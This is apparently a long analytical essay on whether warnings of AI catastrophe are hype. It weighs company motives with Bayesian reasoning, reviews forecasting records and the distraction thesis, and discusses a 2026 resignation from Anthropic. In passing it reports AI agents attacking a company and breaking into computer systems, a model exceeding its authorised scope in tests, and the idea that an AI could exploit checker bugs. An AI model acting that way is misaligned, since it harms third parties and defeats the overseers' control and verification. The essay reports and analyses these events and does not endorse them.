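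Some people also issue warnings when they have something to lose. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies. Resigning can bring fame, so it doesn't prove that their motives are pure, but it would be an unlikely way to help Anthropic sell its products.

Ó hÉigeartaigh offers another explanation for why people at AI companies expect so much from AI. People who think present methods will soon produce very powerful machines are more likely to apply for jobs there. Similarly, most people who work for a lifeboat charity think the sea is dangerous, but few came to think so because of their salaries.

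Money could still affect which warnings the public hears. A company may employ a hundred people with sincere opinions and publicise only the three whose opinions suit it. Seymour seems to suspect something like this when he describes Hubinger's statement as officially approved. This version of the second step is better because it doesn't require anyone to lie.

Companies' actions are harder to fake than their statements. The New Republic argues that Amodei's proposed remedies, such as transparency laws, are too mild for someone who really expects a catastrophe within a year or two. But it adds that if one company stopped, its staff would join competitors and its investors would sue. If that is right, a frightened executive might behave as Amodei does.

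In August and September 2026 OpenAI paused some of the training of its most capable models. It also reportedly shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Idle computers and delayed products are expensive, so these decisions are hard to explain as advertising. But OpenAI's agents had attacked another company in July, and OpenAI had lawyers, customers and regulators to think about. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI was worried about losing control of its agents, and weaker evidence that it feared human extinction.

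The third step doesn't follow even if the first two are true. Suppose a man selling fire extinguishers tells a householder that her kitchen wiring is dangerous. He would say that to almost anyone, so his warning is weak evidence, but that doesn't show the wiring is safe. She should ask an electrician and avoid using the sockets in the meantime.

We can use the odds formula again to compare the chance that a company would issue a warning if the danger were real with the chance that it would if the danger weren't. If the two are equal, the warning shouldn't change our estimate. But suppose we thought the danger was 20 per cent likely to be real, and the company would issue a warning 90 per cent of the time if it were and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. The warning would then raise our estimate to about 27 per cent. The company's motive makes its warning much weaker evidence, but the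 warning still slightly supports the claim that the danger is real.

A company's warning counts against the claim only if the company is more likely to give it when the danger isn't real. If the chance of a warning were 30 per cent for a real danger and 60 per cent for an imaginary one, a warning would lower the probability that the danger is real from 20 to about 11 per cent. Newport comes close to arguing this in *Dear AI Companies*, where he imagines the Ford Motor Company publishing an elegant report about its worry that its best-selling trucks might burst into flames. Such a report would be absurd, because a company that believed this would hardly advertise it.

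The comparison with Ford leaves out who would be harmed. A truck that catches fire can kill the person who bought it, so buyers would choose another make. If AI killed everyone, a customer who had refused to buy it would be no safer, and in the meantime she would have gone without a useful program. A warning of extinction may therefore cost an AI company fewer sales than a warning about fire would cost Ford. If so, the company loses little by giving the warning, whether or not it is true. That is a reason to treat the warning as weak evidence for the claim, but not as evidence against it.

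Ignoring what a company says is more reasonable when better evidence is available. Nobody had to take OpenAI's word that its Navier–Stokes code compiled, because outsiders could run it themselves. But when only the company can examine a model, ignoring the company may leave outsiders with no information. Sending in inspectors whom the company doesn't pay would be more useful.

Some critics of big technology firms also see limits in dismissing AI as hype. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer worry about these firms' alliance with the far right and about a crisis in employment. They think that calling AI hype or a con, or calling fears about it advertising, is a dangerously inadequate way to understand what is happening.

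### Who gains from doubt

The same test applies to people who deny the danger. ITWeb compares AI companies that warn about superintelligence with the tobacco industry, which fought measures against smoking, and with a large fossil fuel producer whose public statements contradicted its own climate projections. But the tobacco and fossil fuel companies made money by telling people that their products were safer than they were, so the comparison fits an AI company that plays down the danger better than one that warns about it.

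Such companies exist, or could easily come to exist. In 2017 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible". His company was developing AI and had good reason to want the public to think of software as harmless. A company in that position could say that experts disagree, which is true, and that governments should wait until the experts agree. It wouldn't have to prove that superintelligence is impossible. Agreement might take a very long time, because nobody can experiment on a machine that doesn't exist yet.

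A company that wanted to spread doubt about superintelligence wouldn't have to pay for it. Plenty of researchers sincerely think superintelligence is a fantasy, and a lobbyist could quote them. Some of these researchers have interests of their own. Britain cut its funding for AI after a critical report in 1973, partly because the field had promised too much, and people who remember such cuts may want to distance their work from grand predictions. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI would also be subject to any new rules about it, whereas doctors could study smoking without working for a tobacco company.

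Politicians can gain from reassurance as well. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes President Trump's plan of March 2026, which sought American dominance in AI by building data centres quickly and would have overridden the states' own rules. Such a plan is easier to defend to voters who aren't afraid of the technology. Writers have smaller stakes. Bender and Hanna have a book to sell, but so do Yudkowsky and Soares. O'Connell tells his readers that Anthropic owes him several thousand dollars from a legal settlement with authors, but he has held his view for ten years, so the money hardly explains it.

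Neither these interests nor Anthropic's show whether the danger is real. In the case of tobacco, people could know that smoking was dangerous without knowing the companies' motives. Internal documents that came out in the 1990s revealed that the companies had encouraged doubt for decades. But in 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill had already compared hospital patients with and without lung cancer, and found far more heavy smokers among those who had it.

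## When doubt is justified

It is hard to test whether a machine has ideas beyond human understanding. If scientists can't explain something the machine did, a believer can count that as support. If they explain it later, the believer can say it wasn't one of the incomprehensible ideas after all. Defended this way, the claim fits any result, so the results give no reason to believe it.

deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, makes a similar objection to runaway AI, the idea that a machine could keep improving itself until it had godlike intelligence. He argues that nobody has said exactly what would count as this happening, so nobody can ever show that a prediction of it was wrong. He also points out how much has to happen in the usual story. An AI must gain the ability to improve itself, become superintelligent, acquire intentions of its own and want to destroy humanity.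 If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole story would have a chance of 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent.

That is a good reason to doubt the whole story, but a machine could have ideas nobody understands without having any intentions, hostile or otherwise. People can also make vague predictions more precise. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this in a form that people can check, which it gives a chance of about 6 per cent.

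### What "extraordinary" means

Sceptics often say that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, meaning that it seemed unlikely before we looked at the evidence.

Bayes' rule, the odds formula already applied to companies' warnings, shows why this matters. Suppose a claim has a prior of 1 per cent, and we then find evidence that is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Among 10,000 such claims, 100 would be true. If the evidence turns up for half of the true claims and 5 per cent of the false ones, it turns up for 50 true claims and 495 false ones. The chance that our claim is true is therefore 50 in 545, or about 9 per cent, so it is still probably false even though the evidence was good.

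Someone who started at 20 per cent would reach 71 per cent on the same evidence. Two reasonable people can therefore read the same report and disagree without either being biased.

Extraordinary evidence can also consist of several ordinary pieces. A second piece as strong as the first would raise the probability from 9 to 50 per cent, and a third would raise it to 91, but only if the pieces are independent. When newspapers around the world repeated Alpöge's joke about a 250,000-page explanation, they added no evidence beyond his own statement.

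*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a real example of small changes in confidence. Computer scientists want to know whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Aaronson was 97 per cent sure that the answer is no. He dropped to 95 per cent after AI systems refuted a stronger conjecture that supported the same answer, then rose to 96 per cent after they proved an algebraic version of the claim he believes. The second change moved his odds from 19:1 to 24:1, so he treated a historic proof as only about 1.3 times likelier if he was right than if he was wrong.

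Bayes' rule doesn't supply the prior. Someone who compares superintelligence with past predictions that the world was about to be transformed will start with a low prior, while someone who compares it with machines overtaking people at chess, Go and mathematics will start with a higher one. Neither comparison is obviously right, so a sceptic who calls the idea extraordinary still has to explain why.

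### Thorstad's case and a reply

Thorstad doubts the singularity hypothesis because of how much growth it requires. According to the hypothesis, self-improving machines will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate, until they exceed us by about as much as we exceed mice. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but objects to the growth that is supposed to follow. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, whereas in one of Bostrom's models it does so in under eighteen months.

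Fast growth often slows down. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will instead level off at about 11 billion. Good ideas also become harder to find once the easy ones have been found. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Chips kept improving between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put far more money and people into the work, while research productivity fell eighteenfold.

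A defender of the hypothesis could reply that these researchers were people, whose abilities didn't double with each success. Suppose each doubling of a machine's ability takes twice as much research as the last, but a machine with double the ability does three times as much research in a year. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second takes eight and the third just over five. If the improved machine does only one and a half times as much research, the second takes sixteen months and the third about twenty-one. So harder problems don't by themselves rule out an explosion. Thorstad could fairly answer that the defender has to show that the first set of numbers is realistic, and that even then physical limits would eventually end the growth.

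His argument also does not rule out slower progress. Machines could overtake people over fifty years without an intelligence explosion, and AlphaZero found new chess ideas without redesigning itself.

Thorstad concludes that advocates of the singularity have the burden of proof and haven't met it, not that the singularity is impossible. That seems right as a rule about what to believe, though anyone who says that machines will never exceed us has a burden too. Decisions about what to do can place the burden differently. A court acquits a defendant when the evidence is inconclusive, but an aviation authority grounds an aircraft until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe.

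### A review of 81 papers

In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined how well academic papers support claims that AI could cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe. They searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science in September 2024 and got 233 results. They removed 45 duplicates, then rejected 78 papers after reading the abstracts and another 29 after closer reading, leaving 81. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

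They found that many papers defined AI by comparing it with humans. Many also assumed that machines would become conscious or something similar, without evidence that they could. Others gave precise probabilities for events that nobody has observed. One speculated that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Hardly any discussed the chips, money and politics that such machines would depend on, although Thorstad's paper, which was in the sample, did.

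The review has weaknesses of its own. Bareis and colleagues describe their findings with words like "many" instead of counts, so readers can't tell whether a fault affected thirty papers or sixty. They deliberately looked for rhetoric and omissions. They acknowledge that the databases don't cover every scientific view, and the search left out books such as Bostrom's. A weak defence of a claim also isn't evidence that the claim is false. But their complaint about the probabilities is fair, because giving a guess to two decimal places makes it look more scientific than it is.

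They also say that such futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. This is too strong for predictions with dates. A paper in their sample by Leonard Dung argues that AI will have permanently disempowered humanity by 2100, a prediction that will be disproved if people are still in charge then.

### Predictions that went too far

Some predicted dates for human-level AI have already passed. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that people would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. Both men knew as much about AI as anyone alive, yet their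 predictions were wrong by decades.

A milder recent case is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, in which machines go from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), their own assessment of the first year, found that measured progress went at about 65 per cent of the pace they had predicted. For example, they expected the best score on a well-known programming test to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded their forecast, and most of their descriptions of events were on schedule. Averaging the individual predictions gives a pace of 75 per cent, but they trust this figure less because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power.

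At 65 per cent of the pace, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of at the end of 2027. That would be a much smaller mistake than Simon's, but this estimate assumes that the rest of the story happens at all, which we can't tell from the first year.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that he and his colleagues wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, though adding detail makes any story less likely to come true. So it was not quite a forecast, but its overall timing was close to what Kokotajlo expected when they began writing.

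Kokotajlo's earlier forecasting had been better. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right in a 2021 post about the years up to 2026. Two of his mistakes were expecting things too late. He expected AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and the US to limit chip exports to China in 2024, but both happened in 2022. Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

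### Predictions that fell short

Alexander accuses Pinker of underestimating AI at every stage since 2019. In one of the remarks he quotes, from 2023, Pinker noted that AI systems couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had also been alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." AI has improved enormously since then, but exponential growth means growth by the same percentage in every period, and Pinker's remark doesn't specify a measure. It is therefore almost as hard to refute as the prophecies he objects to. It is also a weaker claim than the one Alexander attributes to Pinker in his summary, that it was implausible that AI would become any more intelligent than it already was.

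The psychologist Gary Marcus's claims are easier to check because they are more specific. He pointed out that early GPT models couldn't say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that later models would manage it, and GPT-4 did. Marcus published an article called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. Two months later he listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029. One was to take any proof from the mathematical literature and convert it into a form a computer can check. AI systems wrote millions of lines of such proofs in 2026, so he may well be wrong about that, although a machine that can convert some proofs can't necessarily convert them all. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which looks like a safer prediction for now.

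People not known as sceptics also guessed too low. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). It reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. According to Understanding AI, its superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year. A single success doesn't prove that 10 per cent was wrong, since things with a 10 per cent chance happen one time in ten, and judging a forecaster takes many forecasts.

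Lists like these are easy to cherry-pick. A sceptic can start with Simon and a believer with Marcus, and each can fill a page with true statements. Some items would suit both lists. In August 2026 Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* correctly reported that Claude had not proved the Riemann hypothesis, and added that the problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Anyone who ignored the next announcement for that reason would have been wrong in November.

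A fairer method is to have many people answer the same questions before anyone knows the answers. In one survey that AI Futures Project mentions, people expected AI to score 88 per cent on the programming test by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81. The same people predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned. A forecaster at Planned Obsolescence who registered predictions in December 2024 made both mistakes too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also found that forecasters as a group had overshot, but suggests that they shouldn't change their views much as a result. On this evidence, neither side can claim that forecasters always err in the same direction.

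### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

People can also avoid cherry-picking by naming a test in advance. In December 2024, Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. He told them they would predictably get this news one day, so they might as well feel that way now. After the proof appeared in November 2026, he wrote that it was the mathematical result people had most clearly named beforehand as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI.

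The record supports him only partly. Older writing on AI safety often mentions the Riemann hypothesis, but to illustrate the danger of what a machine might do to reach its goal. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a machine that is asked for a proof and turns the whole solar system into a computer to find one, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a similar story. Claude did not need resources on that scale.

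Yudkowsky's post treats the proof as a sign of progress, but in this passage he doesn't say exactly what it would show or what people should conclude if it never came, and a test needs both. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, came closer to such a test at the time. He suggested that people should feel the shock at once, then undo a little of it each day the expected date moved further away. Under that rule, a long delay would have counted against fast progress.

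The date surprised nearly everyone. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in 2035, and Tao had recently suggested 2050. thezvi also reports that when someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within a 40-day period, it answered 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not to wonder why anybody was asking, since the question was itself evidence that something might already have happened.

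In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) bet on the first day that the proof would stand. He admitted that Lean has had bugs, and thought that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit them to prove something false. But he had seen no sign of this, and although several AI results had needed retracting, none of them had a Lean certificate. Four days later he said he had no patience left for the "flat-earthers" who deny proofs that Lean has checked. He was right that small differences between a written proof and its Lean version don't refute the theorem, though they leave the written proof in doubt, as with Navier–Stokes.

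People can accept the theorem and still disagree about what the proof implies for AI. Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing that it has enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 per cent. That level is too low for a weapon, but the same process might soon produce uranium that is enriched enough. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI.

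Understanding AI replies that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. Machines might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can check a machine's proof within hours, and the machine can try again if the proof fails. A couple finds out only on the day whether their seating plan works, and they can't repeat the wedding to test another. AI research is somewhere in between, because people can measure whether a new model is better, but each measurement may take weeks and cost a great deal.

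The proof is strong evidence against the view that AI can never do important new mathematics, because that view made such a proof very unlikely. It is much weaker evidence that machines will soon surpass us at everything. Suppose a proof in 2026 had a 30 per cent chance if that is true, and a 15 per cent chance if machines will excel only where they can check their own work. By Bayes' rule, someone who had given the first possibility 20 per cent and the second 80 per cent should raise the first to 33 per cent.

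### What would count as evidence

A claim that a machine has exceeded human concepts would be testable if independent checks confirmed the machine's results, sustained attempts to explain them failed, and they kept working in new cases. For example, a machine might design alloys for jet engines, and laboratories with no ties to its owner might confirm that these alloys last twice as long as any others. The machine would keep succeeding for ten years, with metals and temperatures that were new to it. Metallurgists would still be unable to explain why its designs work, despite having full access to the machine, plenty of money and help from other AI systems.

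The independent check would rule out fraud, and the new cases would make luck very unlikely. The new cases would also exclude things that have no explanation because they are arbitrary. A safe's combination, for example, may be 7-31-12 for no reason and work every time, but it opens only one safe.

One good explanation would refute the claim that the alloys are beyond human understanding, but failed attempts to explain them would only make it more likely. Suppose we think that if people can understand the alloys, they have an 80 per cent chance of doing so within ten years. Ten years of failure would then be five times as likely if the alloys are beyond us as if they aren't, which would raise a prior of 1 per cent to only about 5 per cent. We also wouldn't know whether the machine's idea was merely too long for anyone to hold in mind or impossible for any human to represent.

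The Riemann proof has passed its independent checks, but so far people are making progress in explaining it, and they had a shorter version and a six-page guide within two weeks. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. If they succeed, then by this test the proof will not have exceeded human concepts, even though it is correct.

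## How disputes about hype shape attention and policy

It might take ten years to find out whether alloys designed by a machine were beyond human understanding, but editors, voters and governments decide much sooner how seriously to take such claims, often by asking whether the people making them are exaggerating. A quarrel about hype can shift attention from one danger to another, or lead people to discount a claim because of who else makes it. It can also influence which experts officials consult, who gets research money and jobs, and what a law's terms cover. Researchers have run experiments on attention, but the evidence about money and careers is mostly anecdotal.

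### How the subject became respectable

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a bestseller in 2014, but many people who shared his fears didn't want a public campaign. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains that they preferred closed meetings and long blog posts, partly because they worried that publicity would start a race to build superintelligent AI.

In 2016 an American think tank gave a mock "Luddite award" to a group that included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and called them alarmists. According to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*, the journal *Nature* published an editorial defending the group's "legitimate concerns".

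In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) replied that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. A month later, Nature published the editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

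The two editorials don't quite contradict each other, since a concern can be legitimate and still get too much attention. But people who raised the concern in 2016 were mocked, and by 2023 the heads of companies that sold AI were among those raising it. That may partly explain the change of tone, though AI was also causing more identifiable harm by then.

Politicians took up the subject anyway. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) mentions remarks by the British prime minister and the American president, and a meeting of the UN Security Council. By September 2026, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known academics in AI, were publishing a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

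Signatures from famous people made the subject respectable but did not improve the arguments. ChatGPT did add some evidence, because it let people see what a machine could now do.

### The distraction thesis

The distraction thesis is the claim that talk of far-reaching AI dangers draws attention away from present harms. A 2023 editorial in Nature described two ways this could happen. The idea of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating technology firms. It also lets a narrow group of executives and engineers dominate the discussion.

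The thesis that fears about future AI distract from its present harms was popular again in the autumn of 2026. Jacobin introduced Seymour's article by saying that the extinction fantasy "distracts from the real damage AI is already doing". The science writer Philip Ball made the same complaint in the title of his column, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026). In Prospect he listed some of these problems, such as lost jobs and the energy that data centres use. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected that talk of future machines and rivalry with China draws attention away from problems like discrimination by algorithms.

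The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is true only if those harms get less attention than they otherwise would. A lot of talk about extinction isn't enough to show this, because attention to extinction can grow without reducing attention to present harms.

### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't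 affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted readers from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

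| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 fits the distraction thesis. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so a few striking differences would probably turn up by chance. After they adjusted for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and it didn't appear again in the larger third study. Of the other differences, only the rise of 0.18 met that standard. In all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

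The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about biased software or lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence about budgets and legislation. A participant can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose which to discuss. The experiments also compared people who had read about extinction with people who had read nothing, whereas an editor who prints a story about extinction has to leave something else out. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

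Polls suggest that the public pays little attention to AI. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which 40 per cent of Americans expected AI to be bad for society and 16 per cent expected it to be good. But AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* reports that only about half a per cent of people in Gallup polls name AI or computer technology as the most important issue.

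Warnings of extinction may not hold people's attention for long. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, although such warnings had become more common. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) suggest some reasons: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect a story about the end of humanity to their own lives. Messages about jobs or mental health worried people more. If that is right, talk of extinction can't have drawn much public attention away from present harms, though it might still distract officials.

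Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think news coverage favours warnings of extinction. They say the summer's attacks by AI agents got orders of magnitude fewer headlines than Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But reports on Coxon could also draw attention to the attacks. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, for example, mentioned models that had broken into real computer systems. A systematic count of that autumn's coverage would be a better test than anyone's impression, but nobody seems to have published one.

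### Laws and budgets

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for machines that don't exist yet. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is real, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

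Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Politicians were still passing laws about existing technology. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald's 2023 analysis, *Attention on existential risk from AI*, as evidence that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it were still receiving money.

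One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction, so readers may want to check the examples. A bigger weakness is that interest in AI ethics might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, cleaning a model's training data may reduce bias but do nothing to prevent extinction.

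O'Shaughnessy offers defenders of the thesis a better example. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies that covered only models more powerful than any then in use. The commitments therefore left out most problems with products already on sale, such as unreliability. When Sam Altman proposed AI licences to Congress that year, he likewise said they were not meant for what existing models could do.

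In these cases the wording left out present harms. It is less clear that talk of superintelligence caused the omission, because O'Shaughnessy says the commitments mirrored what companies had lobbied for. Without fear of future machines, the White House might have obtained broader commitments or none.

Fear of the future can also help people who want action on present problems. In November 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a ban on superintelligence and a halt to new data centres in the same statement, according to Common Dreams. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this pattern is normal. Experiments have counted against the distraction thesis as a claim about public opinion. Some documents support the thesis, but nobody has measured the overall effect of any distraction on laws or spending.

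### One resignation and several readings

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's seven posts about his resignation had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as a well-known resignation from OpenAI received. Hubinger replied within two hours. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for dealing with it, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

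Some people took this as confirmation from inside the industry. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka şirketi Anthropic araştırmacısı Coxon'un istifası yankı uyandırdı* quotes the investor Bill Ackman, who called it worrying, and a journalist who described it as another dire warning from an insider. Paddo reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

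Others thought the episode looked planned. L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?* describes the case made by David Sacks, an investor who had advised President Trump on AI until March. The Wall Street Journal published an article within hours, and Sacks said someone he knew had seen the article 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. Several of the first people to share the posts worked for groups that wanted stricter regulation, and Anthropic was preparing to go public.

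L'ADN notes that nobody can check the 18 minutes any more, because the newspaper updated its article. Even if Sacks is right, people who resign in protest often talk to a journalist first, and doing so doesn't make their warnings false. The share sale gave Anthropic a reason to want attention, but companies must be extremely careful about what they say before such a sale, and few lawyers would advise an employee to announce that the company had no plan. Coxon told the news site Axios that he had left after four months, two months too early to keep any of his shares.

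Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hardly anyone considered a third possibility, that the warnings were sincere but wrong. They don't believe anyone coordinated the response. They think people who work on AI safety, already anxious about the summer's attacks, seized on a story that journalists wanted to cover.

Much of the argument was about who else was making the claim. Left-wing critics distrusted the warnings because they came from rich companies, while The Dossier, on the right, distrusted them because they came from effective altruists (members of a charitable movement with many followers in AI safety) and from experts who might gain power from new rules. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) describes false claims about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and an unsupported claim that he was a Democratic operative. Marcus rejects the forecast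 but defended Coxon against these attacks.

Experiments could measure how much the source of a warning matters by attributing the same warning to a company, a senator or a professor. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of their headlines but not the source of the warning, so their study didn't measure this effect.

People also read the attack on Hugging Face in opposite ways. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes one account in which the agents are independent minds that threaten humanity, and another in which they are overhyped business software. The Dossier prefers an explanation closer to the second, that engineers had set up the tests badly, which gave the agents access to the internet. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain what the agents did once they had access. Breakthrough Journal takes a more sensible position, that software can do terrible damage without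 a will of its own.

### Who counts as an expert

Ball complains that journalists barely asked what qualified Coxon and Hubinger to make such forecasts. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators, and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

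Marcus more usefully distinguishes between knowing what people at AI companies believe and knowing whether they are right. Coxon can report what they believe because he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. But whether machines could kill everyone also depends on how wars work, and training language models gives him no special knowledge of that. The critics' expertise is limited in the same way. A linguist may know better than an engineer whether a program understands a sentence, but is no better placed to judge whether it can break into a bank.

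In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price recalls that before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice to delay the launch, and managers overruled them. Price concludes that experts often have to say unwelcome things, and that disliking the message is no reason to doubt the messenger. But he admits that the Challenger engineers had designed the parts they were worried about, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence.

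In November, days after the Riemann announcement, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people could lose control of it. The same dispute followed. Common Dreams quotes two objections. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed about the danger but pointed out that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down. He wanted governments rather than the industry to set the agenda. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denied that superintelligence was coming and said that the risk was "technofascists".

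As Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg said that AI's current problems deserved our full attention. Meta has since taken a different position, and a critic could find a profit motive behind either one.

The choice of experts can affect policy by changing where officials discuss it. O'Shaughnessy argues that once officials treat AI as a security matter, they discuss it in places like the National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have no seat. This doesn't show what those groups and countries would have changed if they had taken part.

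### Money, careers and words

Marcus says that every time people warn that AI will kill us all, investors put billions more into AI. He also estimates that people who give such warnings have raised close to a billion dollars for their own work. But new products and rising sales could also have attracted investors, so the timing doesn't show that the warnings caused the investment.

The evidence on careers consists of individual cases. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, then founded her own institute and won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026. Coxon gave up his shares. O'Shaughnessy reports that in 2023 many companies were laying off staff who worked on present harms while their executives talked about future ones. These cases show that people who speak out can lose jobs or money, but not that talk of extinction moved jobs or grants from one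 field to another. Testing that would require following many applicants and budgets over several years.

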